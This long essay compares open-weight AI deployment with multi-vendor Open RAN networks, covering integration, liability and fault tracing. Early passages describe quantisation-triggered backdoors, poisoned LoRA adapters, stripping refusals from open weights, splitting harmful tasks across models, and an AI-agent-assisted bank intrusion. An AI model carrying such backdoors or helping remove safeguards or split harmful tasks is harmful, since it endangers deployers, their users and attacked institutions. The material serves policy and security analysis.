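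The remedy is fairly easy, because a template is a short text file and anyone who has the files can compare it with the developer's original. The developer cannot check copies it does not know about, and the housing association cannot check because it rents the model and never receives the file. That leaves the host, but nothing obliges it to make the comparison, and it may have a good reason to use a different template, as the repairs to Kimi K2's template showed.

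Compressed copies are more troubling, because every party who handled the model might have tested it honestly. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues prepared models that behaved normally at full precision but badly after being compressed by standard quantisation. They tried three models and nine common compression formats. In the most successful case, the compressed copy wrote insecure code at a rate 88.7 percentage points higher than the original.

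In this experiment, the original weights pass inspection and the compression software has no fault, but the two together produce a harmful model. A laboratory that certified only the original weights would have missed the problem. The volunteer who made the compressed copy and the host could each have noticed it by testing that copy, but either might reasonably rely on the developer's published results. This risk is a stronger reason than lost accuracy for a test centre to certify one exact copy of the weights instead of a model's name.

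The third part is the adapter. *LoRATK* (2025) examined how users download adapters from strangers and combine them. It found that an attacker with few resources could add hidden harmful behaviour to other people's adapters, which still did their advertised jobs. A user who judged such an adapter by its usefulness would see nothing wrong. Its original maker could recognise the alteration only after learning that an altered version existed.

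Testing every combination of adapters is infeasible. A collection of 1,000 adapters for the same model contains 499,500 pairs, and nobody publishes a list of which pairs people use. A deployer can still test the combination it intends to run.

Digital signatures would solve part of the problem. A signature can prove that a file has not changed since a named party published it, which would expose an altered template or adapter passed off as the original. A signature would not have helped with the compressed copies, because the harm was already in the file the developer released. Open RAN operators face the same limit with signed software updates, although they at least have a contract with whoever signed.

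### Removing a model's safeguards

In the cases discussed so far, the victim is the deployer or its users, and someone else has tampered with the system they receive. But the person who alters an open-weight model is often the one who intends to use it.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, but anyone who holds the weights can train that refusal away. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report thousands of variants on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues think this was sensible but object that OpenAI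 made the judgment without external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and published no comparable evaluation.

The stakes have since risen. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, based on a seven-month investigation of Chinese models, discusses the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026, an American developer found that the model could build complete software exploits without human help, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. According to the committees, stripping away the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

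The comparison with Open RAN is weakest when the person running a system removes its safeguards. A mobile operator could switch off the security features of its own equipment, but the regulator knows who the operator is and where the equipment is, and the supplier usually has a contract with the operator. Someone who downloads a model's weights can remove a safeguard without telling anyone. The developer does not know that the safeguard is gone, cannot restore it and cannot take the weights back. Stronger specifications would not change this, because the person who controls the system does not want the protection.

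The committees cite the Huawei precedent, which cost the United States $5 billion in a programme to replace equipment. They concede that it understates the difficulty, since a model can end up in other products under a new name and is far harder to locate than a radio. Their main concern is American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, but the difficulty of locating a model applies to any developer's open weights.

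Few people can run the largest open-weight models on their own machines, so many would-be attackers still need a host, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. Keeping the weights closed does not prevent misuse, but it lets the developer repair a safeguard for everyone at once, which nobody can do for copies already downloaded. However, Özcan and colleagues note that open weights allow independent researchers to examine and stress-test models directly, and some of the flaws they find would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

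### The South Korean banks

An attacker can also assemble a system from several suppliers' parts. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt divided harmful tasks between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one that did not, and completed the tasks far more often than with either model alone. Each developer could have missed this danger even after testing its own model thoroughly.

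In late September 2026, someone began breaking into South Korean financial institutions. At least nine banks were targeted, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Of the banks that gave figures, Shinhan Bank was the worst affected, with about 25,000 customers' data exposed. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) puts the total at 68,000 people or more.

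The security company CrowdStrike published its findings on October 7 in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had used ARTEX, an open-source program that automates penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. ARTEX has no model of its own and must connect to one. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker mainly connected it to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also ran Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

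The House committees present the breaches as an early warning about Chinese open-weight models, and name the open-source tool and the DeepSeek model. The news reports confirm both, but give less support to the idea that open weights were decisive. CrowdStrike's researchers, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. In that case the attacker was using a hosted service and may never have downloaded any weights. None of these accounts describes a model with its safeguards removed, and two of the products involved were American and closed.

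The case is better evidence about combining parts from different suppliers, because each party saw at most part of the attack. The developer of ARTEX had published a program and could not see how people used it. If the requests did go through a reseller, DeepSeek would probably have seen the reseller's account and not the attacker's. Requests that Claude Code sent to other companies' models would not necessarily have reached Anthropic's models. The banks could see traffic arriving, but Korean police found that most of the 28 internet addresses they had identified by October 8 were used to hide its source.

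CrowdStrike could put the fragments together only because the attacker had left chat histories and configuration files in open folders on the attacking servers. The files contained a CV for a 26-year-old in Guangdong, but Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, notes that a date of birth given earlier did not match that age, and that CrowdStrike could not firmly tie the details to the attacker. When she wrote, the authorities had neither identified nor charged anyone.

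The developer of ARTEX, known only by the handle Autumn-27, responded within a day of CrowdStrike's report. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), the developer ended public releases and support, opposed any illegal use and accepted no responsibility for it. The project's page had already carried a notice against using the program on real systems. Taking the page down could stop new downloads from it, but people could still use the copies they already had. On October 29, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a second group that had used ARTEX, again with a DeepSeek model, against several high-value targets.

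## The integrator, and why most operators kept a single supplier

Tests and security rules make faults rarer in a mixed system, but someone still has to put the parts together and keep them working. In Open RAN, that is the integrator's job. In 2022 Peter Jarich, head of the research firm GSMA Intelligence, said integration was the biggest concern he heard from operators, according to Fierce Network's *Integration challenges still cloud open RAN*. They liked being able to mix suppliers but did not know who would integrate the parts.

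### What the job involves

An integrator selects products that might work together and configures each to suit the others. It tests the combination, diagnoses failures and gets the suppliers to fix them. Once the network is live, the integrator repeats much of this for every upgrade and helps the operator's staff when something breaks.

In a conventional network, the equipment supplier does most of the integration out of the operator's sight. Vodafone's *System Integration White Paper* (2022) explains that the supplier tests everything in its own facilities and delivers a system ready to install. In a multi-vendor RAN, no single company is responsible for the whole system.

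The paper gives Vodafone's integration times, before full automation.

| Change to the network | Weeks |
|---|---:|
| New radio unit for one frequency band | 24 |
| New radio unit for two bands | 26 |
| New massive MIMO radio unit, which has many small antennas | 32 |
| New server | 24 |
| Software or firmware upgrade | 6 |

Upgrades take the least time but never stop. If five suppliers each issue two a year, and one team spends six weeks on each in turn, a year's upgrades take 60 weeks. The operator can pay for more teams, skip upgrades and live with known flaws, or combine several upgrades into one tested package, as Vodafone now does. Vodafone's *Best Practices and Lessons Learned from Open RAN Commercial Deployment* (2026) describes new jobs, such as package manager and release manager, for people who keep the products in a package consistent with one another. A single-supplier network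 needs these people too, but they work for the supplier.

### Four candidates

The operator can do the integration itself, as NTT DOCOMO does. DOCOMO has mixed suppliers since 4G, and it traces its early integration failures to ambiguous specifications and suppliers that worked in isolation. For 5G, it acted as the intermediary between them. It advises other operators to begin with the fronthaul, for example by adding another company's radio units when they introduce a new frequency band. Even DOCOMO recommends keeping some suppliers' proprietary connections to the management software until the standards mature.

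Few operators could copy this quickly. Sadayuki Abeta, DOCOMO's head of Open RAN, said that most had neither the experience nor the capability to do the integration themselves (Sbeglia Nin, 2023, *Achieving interoperability in a disaggregated, multi-vendor network*). DOCOMO's list of necessary skills includes radio engineering, cloud computing, software development and, above all, project management.

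A main equipment supplier can also act as the integrator. In 2023 AT&T gave Ericsson a $14 billion Open RAN contract, though Dell, Intel and a division of Fujitsu also supply parts of the network. Critics objected that Open RAN was supposed to weaken companies like Ericsson, but AT&T's network chief, Yigal Elbaz, said of Ericsson in Fierce Network's *AT&T's Yigal Elbaz on the state of open RAN*, "They are open – as open as I want them to be." With most of the network in one contract, AT&T presumably has one company to call about most faults. The drawback is a conflict of interest. Kirby (2023) points out in *Open RAN* that the supplier may have to integrate its competitors' products and has little incentive to do it well.

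An outside firm with no equipment to sell avoids this conflict, and suppliers may trust it with confidential information they would not show a rival. Kirby adds that it can give the operator "a single throat to choke", the industry's phrase for one party to hold responsible. In 2023 such firms were scarce, since equipment suppliers had always done the work. They have more business now. *Open Network Index* (Attwood, Yigit and Gabriel, 2026), a survey of 50 large operators for the consultancy Analysys Mason in partnership with Dell, found that 68% were working with systems integrators on open networks, up from 40% a year earlier.

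The last candidate for integrator is a shared laboratory. In its 2022 paper, Vodafone proposed a network of suppliers' laboratories that would function as one under its supervision. Each supplier would test its own part, Vodafone's central laboratory would test the whole, and a staging centre would assemble finished base stations for delivery. Vodafone expected this to cost the industry 40% less than the traditional arrangement, in which every supplier builds a complete laboratory and repeats the others' tests. It began a trial with Dell, NEC, Samsung and Wind River for its British network.

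Gabriel Brown, an analyst at Heavy Reading, welcomed the plan in Light Reading but doubted that many national operators could afford a central laboratory, and asked why having one was better than paying an integrator. Public laboratories are cheaper for the operator, but according to UKTIN's *Vodafone Open RAN Lab*, what they can realistically do is limited, so Vodafone needed its own laboratory for its detailed requirements. A public laboratory also has no duty to respond when a live network fails.

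### Disputes over fault

Suppose calls start to drop after an upgrade to the distributed unit. Its supplier shows that the new software follows the specification, and the radio unit's supplier shows that nothing has changed at its end. Both may be right, and each has done the minimum needed to clear its own product. To find the cause, someone has to reproduce the fault with both products in one laboratory, but neither supplier wants to pay for an investigation that may help only the other.

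Vodafone warned in 2022 that the operator and its suppliers could reach a stalemate over a fault if they had no clear procedures for escalating it. It planned two teams to prevent this. One would coordinate the laboratories to reproduce faults, and the other would hold all the suppliers to one product plan and to the operator's performance targets. Brown thought Vodafone still had to explain how it would get the right expert at the right time when the expertise was spread across several companies.

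An integrator can break a stalemate only if the suppliers have to cooperate with it before anyone knows who is at fault. Whether they have to depends on what they agreed when the operator bought the equipment. Four years later, in its 2026 paper, Vodafone was still stressing that no single supplier implicitly guarantees performance across the whole network any more, and that the operator has to define who is responsible for each part of the problem.

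### Dependence on the integrator

In 2022 Vodafone did not want an outside integrator. Its head of Open RAN, Paco Martin, argued that the company would just be trading dependence on an equipment supplier for dependence on an integrator "doing everything for us" (Kinney, 2022, *For Open RAN testing, more vendors means more problems*). He preferred that operators and suppliers collaborate and share what they learned.

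The worry is reasonable because, after a few years, an integrator knows which versions work together, which settings to avoid and why somebody added a particular workaround. An operator can replace a radio unit with another that follows the same published interface, but no interface describes what the integrator knows, so a new integrator might have to rediscover much of it.

Vodafone had said an integrator was not the solution, but by February 2026 it had changed its position. Its new paper presents a third-party system integrator as a key difference from conventional networks. The integrator coordinates the suppliers, checks that their products work together and resolves problems, while Vodafone sets the rules and keeps control of the design. This division of work answers some of Martin's objection, since the integrator no longer does everything, but accepting an integrator is still a considerable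 concession.

DOCOMO now integrates systems for other operators. OREX SAI (2026) describes itself as a joint venture between DOCOMO's international arm and NEC that chooses products and verifies complete systems for operators abroad. In a presentation on Open RAN, NTT DOCOMO offers a "single contact for multi-vendor orchestration". Buyers get the experience of an operator that has done the integration itself, but NEC also sells network equipment, so the conflict of interest that Kirby described could return.

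An operator can depend less on its integrator by keeping the interoperability profile, test results and configuration records itself. Another integrator could then take over with less guesswork. But the operator would need its own engineers who understand those records, and operators often hire an integrator because they lack such engineers.

### What operators bought

Most operators have avoided the problem by buying radios and baseband equipment from the same company. In February 2026 the market research firm Dell'Oro forecast that multi-vendor RAN would make up less than 5% of the market by 2030, down from 5–10% in its earlier forecast. Dell'Oro's Stefan Pongratz said that Open RAN was likely to play a major role in the rest of 5G and the start of 6G, but that multi-vendor RAN was unlikely to (Tomás, *Dell'Oro raises O-RAN outlook on 5G, 6G demand*).

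Dell'Oro made the same distinction in its August report. According to ISE Magazine's *Open RAN Shifts Toward Interface Standardization as Multi-Vendor RAN Remains Subdued* (2026), the firm expects open fronthaul to become the preferred interface among the major non-Chinese suppliers, while most deployments continue to use one supplier on both sides of it. It expects little change in market concentration soon. In 2025 it found that concentration was rising in several regions, according to Microwave Journal.

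Analysys Mason's survey also found that more operators had adopted single-vendor than multi-vendor Open RAN. Of the 50 operators, 12 (24%) had adopted single-vendor Open RAN from a network equipment supplier, up from 16% in 2025, and four (8%) had adopted multi-vendor Open RAN, the same share as the year before. The 8% is consistent with Dell'Oro's lower forecast because the survey counts any operator that has adopted multi-vendor equipment, on whatever scale, while Dell'Oro estimates a share of the whole market.

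An operator that buys open equipment from one supplier can still add another later without replacing everything, which should help it negotiate. But this gives it little leverage in this year's negotiations, because the incumbent can see from Vodafone's figures that a rival's radio would need 24 weeks of integration.

Operators now want more of the integration done before they buy. At a meeting in early 2026 they asked for fewer options in the specifications and a set of pre-integrated systems that smaller operators could also use, according to O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Multiple operators are “getting their hands dirty” deploying O-RAN-based networks!* (2026). Whoever pre-integrates those systems will take over part of the old supplier's role, and perhaps some of its bargaining power.

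### EchoStar's network

The best-known American attempt at multi-vendor RAN, by the satellite television company Dish, ended in bankruptcy. That alone does not show that the number of suppliers was to blame. In 2019 the US Department of Justice approved T-Mobile's merger with Sprint on condition that Dish became the fourth national mobile operator. Dish, which now belongs to EchoStar, took over the prepaid brand Boost Mobile, with about 9.3 million subscribers, and pledged $10 billion for a new network.

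According to Wireless Estimator's *Tower crews lose work*, Dish spent about $7.7 billion between 2020 and mid-2025. It built roughly 24,000 Open RAN sites, which covered about 75% of the US population, and used more than 30 vendors. Those vendors included tower crews and fibre providers, so Dish had fewer than 30 products to integrate, but still a great many. It had not planned to do the integration itself. Its chairman, Charlie Ergen, told investors in 2022 that Dish had ended up in the role because someone had to be the "glue".

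In August 2025 EchoStar agreed to sell spectrum licences to AT&T for $23 billion, and days later it agreed to sell more to SpaceX for $17 billion. It announced it would decommission parts of the radio network and began cutting about 500 jobs. Boost kept its own core network, which manages subscribers and traffic, and now leases radio capacity from AT&T and T-Mobile (de Looper, 2026, *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile*).

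DISH Wireless, the subsidiary that ran the network, filed for bankruptcy on June 30, 2026. A federal judge then released Dish from its commitment to run a national 5G network, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*. By October, Dish had abandoned the network and left thousands of radios with tower companies and landlords (Neenan, 2026, *Tower Companies Own Thousands of Abandoned Dish Radios*).

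Kirby (2025), in *EchoStar’s retreat from its Open RAN deployment serves as a warning*, does not think Open RAN was the main reason for Boost's troubles, but considers the network especially expensive because it was ambitious and combined parts from many vendors. Open RAN also often costs more than conventional equipment at first, and most of the savings come later, so Dish struggled to achieve the low costs that other new operators have used to undercut incumbents.

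The subscriber figures support him. Boost had about 7.3 million subscribers by mid-2025, two million fewer than it started with, and fewer than a million were on postpaid plans that used its own network. Each of its three big rivals had well over 100 million. If integration accounted for a fifth of the $7.7 billion, which is only a guess, and a single supplier would have eliminated that cost, Dish would still have spent more than $6 billion on a network with very few customers.

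Some of those losses had little to do with radio equipment. Boost relied on competitors for coverage and paid them rising wholesale prices. T-Mobile shut down an older network that many Boost customers used, and an outage of Boost's business systems disrupted billing and account access. Boost also never offered much that its rivals lacked.

The effects of regulation are harder to separate from those of integration. Dish's licences set targets for the share of the population it had to cover, so it had to build quickly across the country instead of first getting the suppliers' parts to work together in one region. A company with the same suppliers and more time might have spent less on integration.

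The licences also became worth far more than the network, and EchoStar sold them for $40 billion, more than five times what it had spent on construction. It had debts falling due and a shrinking television business. Excluding certain non-cash items, it put its losses at about $664 million in 2024 and $1.05 billion in 2025. A company in that position might well have sold even if it had bought every radio from a single supplier such as Ericsson.

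There is also a good case that the network worked. In 2025 the testing firm umlaut rated Boost's 5G network the best and most reliable in New York City. Fierce Network's *Boost CTO* notes that the network was nearly empty, which makes good performance much easier, and Boost's technology chief, Eben Albertyn, readily agreed. Better evidence is that Boost was replacing VMware's cloud software with Wind River's. It began the change across its network in late 2024 and expected to finish by early summer without disrupting customers. Albertyn was describing his own unfinished project, but Open RAN was supposed to make it possible to replace a supplier in a live network.

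The bankruptcy also showed that when an operator integrates its own network, everyone who worked on it depends on that operator's solvency. American Tower sought $2 billion in a dispute over unpaid leases and has agreed to take $525 million if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consents. Another tower company, Crown Castle, is pursuing $3.5 billion (Neenan, 2026, in *Dish to Settle With American Tower for $525 Million*). Dish asked the bankruptcy judge to freeze claims against its parent, according to Law360's *Dish Sues To Block Suits By 5G Network Providers*.

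The FCC had anticipated such trouble and, as a condition of the spectrum sales, required a fund for claims arising from the network's construction, operation and decommissioning. The fund pays once the parties settle or a court decides (FCC, 2026). These disputes are about bills, not about whose radio failed, but a single responsible party is still of limited use if it cannot pay.

### Rakuten's longer wait

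Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, also built a new Open RAN network and integrated it largely by itself, with much better results. According to Kirby, it began deployment in 2018, and its mobile business had only just started to make a profit by September 2025. It was still adding suppliers late that year, when Airspan won a contract to provide radio units across its network (Fierce Network's *Despite 2025 turbulence, open RAN poised for a 2026 surge*). Its Symphony business sells the expertise to other operators, including 1&1 in Germany.

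Rakuten shows that a newcomer can act as its own integrator and survive. It is less clear whether this saved money, because Rakuten waited seven years for a profit and had expenses besides its Open RAN network. Elbaz thinks there are only two or three such newcomers in the world, too few to sustain the suppliers. He has a $14 billion interest in the established operators' approach, but the numbers support his view. DOCOMO's success is more relevant to established operators, though it had a decade's head start in mixing suppliers.

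### Who integrates an open-weight system?

No one has to take on the role of integrator for an open-weight system. Whoever controls each step does that part of the integration. The division below is an inference from the roles described earlier, and contracts can change it.

| Integrator's task | Equivalent in an open-weight system | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Choosing the model, the exact copy, the engine and the tools | Application company or deployer chooses the model and tools; host chooses the rest |
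| Configuring | Setting the template, precision, sampling and output limits | Host, with some settings left to its customer |
| Debugging | Finding out why the combination gives bad results | Whoever notices, with help from developers and engine projects |
| Upgrading | Installing new engine versions and model releases | Host, often on its own schedule |
| Supporting | Answering for the complete system | Whoever has promised to, if anyone has |

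A cloud marketplace, which offers many developers' models through one account, seems a promising integrator for the parts it runs, because the company behind it has engineers, money and a contract with the customer. When Azure's version of gpt-oss scored poorly in 2025, Microsoft found the outdated engine and replaced it. But the company does not integrate the customer's own parts, so it does not know whether the customer's documents are out of date or whether the customer's tools return the right record.

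Smaller hosts are in the same position with fewer resources. They compete largely on price and speed, and a customer that pays a fraction of a cent per question is unlikely to get much help with its tenancy database.

An application company comes closest to the arrangement between AT&T and Ericsson. If it sells the housing association a finished assistant, it chooses all the parts and the association has one supplier to complain to. The company also serves many landlords, so it can spread the cost of testing across them. It may rent the model from a host, and then it has to pursue the host over any fault on the host's side. The association would also become dependent on the application company, much as Martin feared.

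The deployer is left with whatever work the others do not do. DOCOMO managed this with decades of engineering experience, and Abeta doubted that most other mobile operators could. A housing association is even less likely to manage it, and may not know that it has become the integrator until the tenant complains.

A deployer can also get the equivalent of a single-supplier base station by renting an open-weight model from its developer, who then supplies the weights, template, parser and host together. Kimi K2's tool calls, for example, were more reliable on Moonshot's own service than on vLLM. The customer could still move to another host later, just as an operator that buys open equipment from one company could change suppliers.

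### Whose responsibility developers think it is

Developers of individual parts seldom volunteer to take responsibility for the whole system. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the “AI supply chain”*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they often thought someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it.

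Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity is ordinary good engineering, and Open RAN depends on it, but it easily leads engineers to feel responsible only for their own code.

One participant used existing open-source components to build machine translation demonstrations. He had not written the underlying framework, so he did not take full responsibility for it. He knew that translations could be biased, but expected the next engineer to understand and handle that. He believed final responsibility "lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he saw as plain facts about how the work was organised, not making excuses.

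Participants who made general-purpose tools felt the least responsible. One compared his work to making a machine that makes pipe, which a customer's customer might turn into gun barrels. Those closer to a finished product saw possible harms more clearly and had more control over who bought it, but they also passed responsibility on, sometimes to managers who dealt with customers. If the makers of the housing association's assistant think this way, nobody will check the notice period, even if each of them does a careful job.

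Some participants accepted responsibility beyond their own module, usually when they had some connection to the people who used it. One company cancelled a contract after newspapers reported what the customer was doing with its software. Another released a framework both as an open-source download and as a download that required an email address. A participant preferred the second because the company then knew who its customers were. A developer of open weights could similarly keep a voluntary register of users, which would at least let it warn them about a faulty template.

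The sample was small, and Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts. They finished the first version in September 2022, before today's market for open-weight language models existed. The interviews also covered what engineers think of their duties, but an engineer who disclaims responsibility in an interview may still fix a reported bug.

Later work describes the same pattern on a larger scale. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds that poor records and divided control create a "nobody's fault" environment where each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations among 20 ways accountability for AI fails, but it relies partly on Widder and Nafus, so it is not independent confirmation.

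*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why deployers cannot just take on all the responsibility that others decline. Suppliers may keep a risk confidential or not know they have created one. A risk may also arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear once the deployer starts using them. The paper proposes keeping the deployer primarily responsible but giving the others a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

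Even a list of the participants is hard to compile. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations and other actors. It omits private deals and covers large model providers best, so it is unlikely to include the volunteer who compressed the housing association's model.

### Do buyers who bear the losses demand more?

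Mobile operators lose money and customers when their networks fail. Many organisations that adopt AI lose much less when it fails, because the harm falls on a tenant, patient or job applicant. This may explain why operators insisted on a responsible supplier while most organisations adopting AI have not. This explanation is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Kirby reported in 2023 that many operators feared they could not hold any one party to account in a multi-vendor network. DCMS had found earlier that operators tried to pass the cost of outages to their suppliers. But operators also kept a single supplier because integration was slow, expensive and beyond their skills, and the market figures don't show how much each reason mattered. DOCOMO and Rakuten suffer from outages too, but they chose to take responsibility themselves. Losses from outages seem to make a buyer insist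 that someone is responsible, and whether that is a supplier or the buyer itself then depends on the buyer's own abilities.

Invented figures can illustrate the incentive for an AI deployer. Suppose the assistant gives 20 tenants a year the wrong notice period, and each mistake costs the tenant £1,200 and the housing association £50 in staff time. An integrator could prevent half of them for £5,000 a year. This would save the tenants £12,000 but the association only £500, so the association has no financial reason to pay for it.

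Moonshot's tests for hosts fit this account. They cover the kinds of fault that its customers suffered and complained about, but not safety failures, which would usually harm people other than those customers. A more innocent explanation, though, is that a correct answer in mathematics is easier to define than a correct refusal.

Deployers also have reasons to care about harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points out that faults that began elsewhere in the chain can damage deployers' reputations or cause them to breach their own contracts. The company in Widder and Nafus's study that cancelled its contract did so to protect its reputation. Some adopters bear nearly all the harm themselves, such as a software firm whose coding agent deletes the firm's files.

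That software firm might still be too small to influence its host, while a large government department has the buying power but may lose little when its system wrongly refuses someone a benefit. Mobile operators had buying power and also bore losses when their systems failed, and relatively few AI deployers are likely to be in that position.

The law can change the first condition by making deployers pay for the harm. If the housing association had to compensate its tenants in full, spending the same £5,000 would save it £12,500 a year. It would still be a small customer of a large host, but it would have a good reason to choose an application company willing to take responsibility for the whole assistant.

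## Monitoring a mixed system, tracing its faults and withdrawing a part

A company that takes responsibility for a whole system still has to detect failures, find the part at fault and replace it. Open RAN gives an operator good tools for detecting and tracing faults. In open-weight AI, several companies each hold part of the evidence, and often nobody knows all the places where a model is running.

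### Measurements, alarms and logs

The distributed and central units use the E2 interface to send the near-real-time controller measurements such as the number of connected phones, their data speeds and the share of radio capacity in use. They send only the measurements the controller has subscribed to. A separate management system collects alarms, settings and longer-term performance figures. Each part also keeps its own log, in whatever detail its supplier chose.

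Liang and Zhang contrast this with conventional networks, which operators manage through the supplier's proprietary system. Some conventional equipment also uses AI to improve performance, but the supplier usually locks it into the hardware, where the operator can do little with it. They also warn that attackers may feed false data to AI systems that manage a network, so an investigator cannot assume that every measurement is accurate.

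The records are useful together only if they agree on when something happened and in which cell. The units at SONIC Labs reported the wrong cell identity, so anyone investigating dropped calls in one cell might have read another cell's figures.

Much of the best evidence comes from routine records such as audit logs, which show who changed what. If the management system sent 1,000 commands to a distributed unit last month and the unit's log contains 980 of them, the log is 98% complete. Completeness matters because an investigator often needs to establish that something did not happen. If a complete log has no entry for a change of settings, the management system did not make one. But if the 20 missing entries all fall in the hour before the fault, the lack of an entry is very weak evidence that no change was made.

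Configuration drift is the difference between the settings an operator approved and those its equipment is running. In SONIC Labs' first fronthaul profile, the slowest packets arrive just as the radio unit's receive window closes. If an engineer working on another fault lets the distributed unit send ten microseconds later than the profile allows, the slowest packets miss the window and the radio unit drops them.

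The radio unit's count of late packets reveals the loss, but a slow network would produce the same count. Comparing the approved settings with the running ones immediately shows whether drift is the cause. If the settings match, the investigator can turn to the network.

Certificates are worth checking early because the operator's staff could easily mistake an expired one for an interoperability fault. A certificate is a digital credential that one unit uses to prove its identity to another, and it expires on a set date. If renewal fails, a link that has worked for a year stops, although nobody has changed either product. The time of the failure will match the expiry time in the certificate, and the renewal records should show whether the unit failed to request a new certificate or the operator's server failed to issue one.

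The supplier can do most of this work in a single-supplier network, but in a mixed one the operator or its integrator has to keep the approved settings for every part and get the suppliers to log the same events.

### Applications that work against each other

The controller can also cause faults, because it runs applications from different suppliers that may be designed for different aims. Engineers classify conflicts between these applications as direct, indirect or implicit.

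In a direct conflict, two applications send different values for the same setting. One might set a cell's transmit power to 40 watts and the other to 20. The controller can detect this by comparing the commands before it sends either, and then apply the operator's order of priority.

In an indirect conflict, different settings affect the same thing. Suppose a phone between a busy cell and a quiet one receives the busy cell at −95 dBm and the quiet one at −94 dBm, where numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal. The network moves the phone only if the quiet cell's signal is at least 3 decibels stronger. It is 1 decibel stronger, so the phone stays in the busy cell.

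One supplier's load-balancing application adds a bonus of 3 decibels to the quiet cell's signal in the comparison. This raises the cell's lead to 4 decibels, which would be enough to move the phone. Meanwhile, another supplier's energy-saving application cuts the quiet cell's power by 3 decibels, or about half, because the cell has few users. The phone now receives that cell at −97 dBm. Even with the bonus, the lead is back to 1 decibel, so the phone does not move.

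The load-balancing application might respond by doubling its bonus to 6 decibels. The phone would then move to a cell whose signal is 2 decibels weaker than the one it left.

Both applications have worked as their suppliers promised, and their logs may contain no errors. If the operator switched off the energy-saving application, the phone would move to a cell with a good signal, but this would not show that the application's supplier had made a mistake. The controller cannot detect the conflict by comparing commands, because no two commands change the same setting. It needs either advance information that power and the bonus both affect where phones connect, or a way to monitor the results of each change and undo the harmful ones.

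Implicit conflicts are the hardest to find because the applications have different aims and nobody has identified a link between their settings. An application that reduces unnecessary handovers might keep phones in crowded cells for longer, causing another that guarantees video speeds to miss its target. An operator may discover this only by reviewing months of measurements. Ten applications make 45 pairs to check, and a conflict may arise only when three applications interact.

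Something similar can happen with an open-weight model. Mei and colleagues found two endpoints where the host added its own system prompt. If a host used such a prompt to request brief answers while the housing association requested every exception to a rule, the association would see that the answers were too short but would not see the host's instruction. No controller compares the two instructions.

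### Who has the evidence

A laboratory that publishes a model's weights does not automatically receive data from the copies that others run. Moonshot can study requests to its own service, but it learns about faults at other hosts from users' complaints or its own tests.

A host sees the requests and replies but not what follows from them. Suppose the housing association's assistant tells a tenant to give four weeks' notice when her tenancy requires eight, and she loses a month's rent. The host has a record of the reply but does not know about the error or the loss. The association learns of both when she complains, but by then it may not be able to find out which copy of the model the host was running when she asked.

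The association could keep some of the missing evidence itself. For each answer, it could record the time, the question, the passages retrieved from its documents, the results of any tool calls and whatever version identifier the host supplied. This would at least show whether the assistant had retrieved text from an old tenancy handbook. The records would include tenants' questions about rent arrears and evictions, so the association would have to limit who could read them and how long it kept them.

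Protecting privacy also makes faults harder to trace further up the supply chain. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, says it runs Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected". That is a sensible precaution, but it means Alibaba cannot detect a fault from Airbnb's traffic.

### How much use can anyone count?

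The two House committees that drew the comparison with Huawei also tried to find out how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They announced their results on November 20 in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They concluded that such models were already widely used across the economy, but that much of this use was hard to track.

They had the power to ask companies directly and studied three: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one of Airbnb's customised Qwen models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash said it had approved 25 Chinese model families and put them to "non-trivial" use, which it defined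 as spending at least $5,000 on running each one.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures can reveal little about how widely companies use Chinese AI. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, for example, had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Telecoms regulators looking for Huawei equipment, by contrast, could at least start from sales.

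Download counts are the obvious substitute, but they don't measure how much a model is used. The committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. One download might serve 80,000 conversations a day, while another might sit unopened on a student's laptop. The counts also miss customers who rent a model, because they don't download it.

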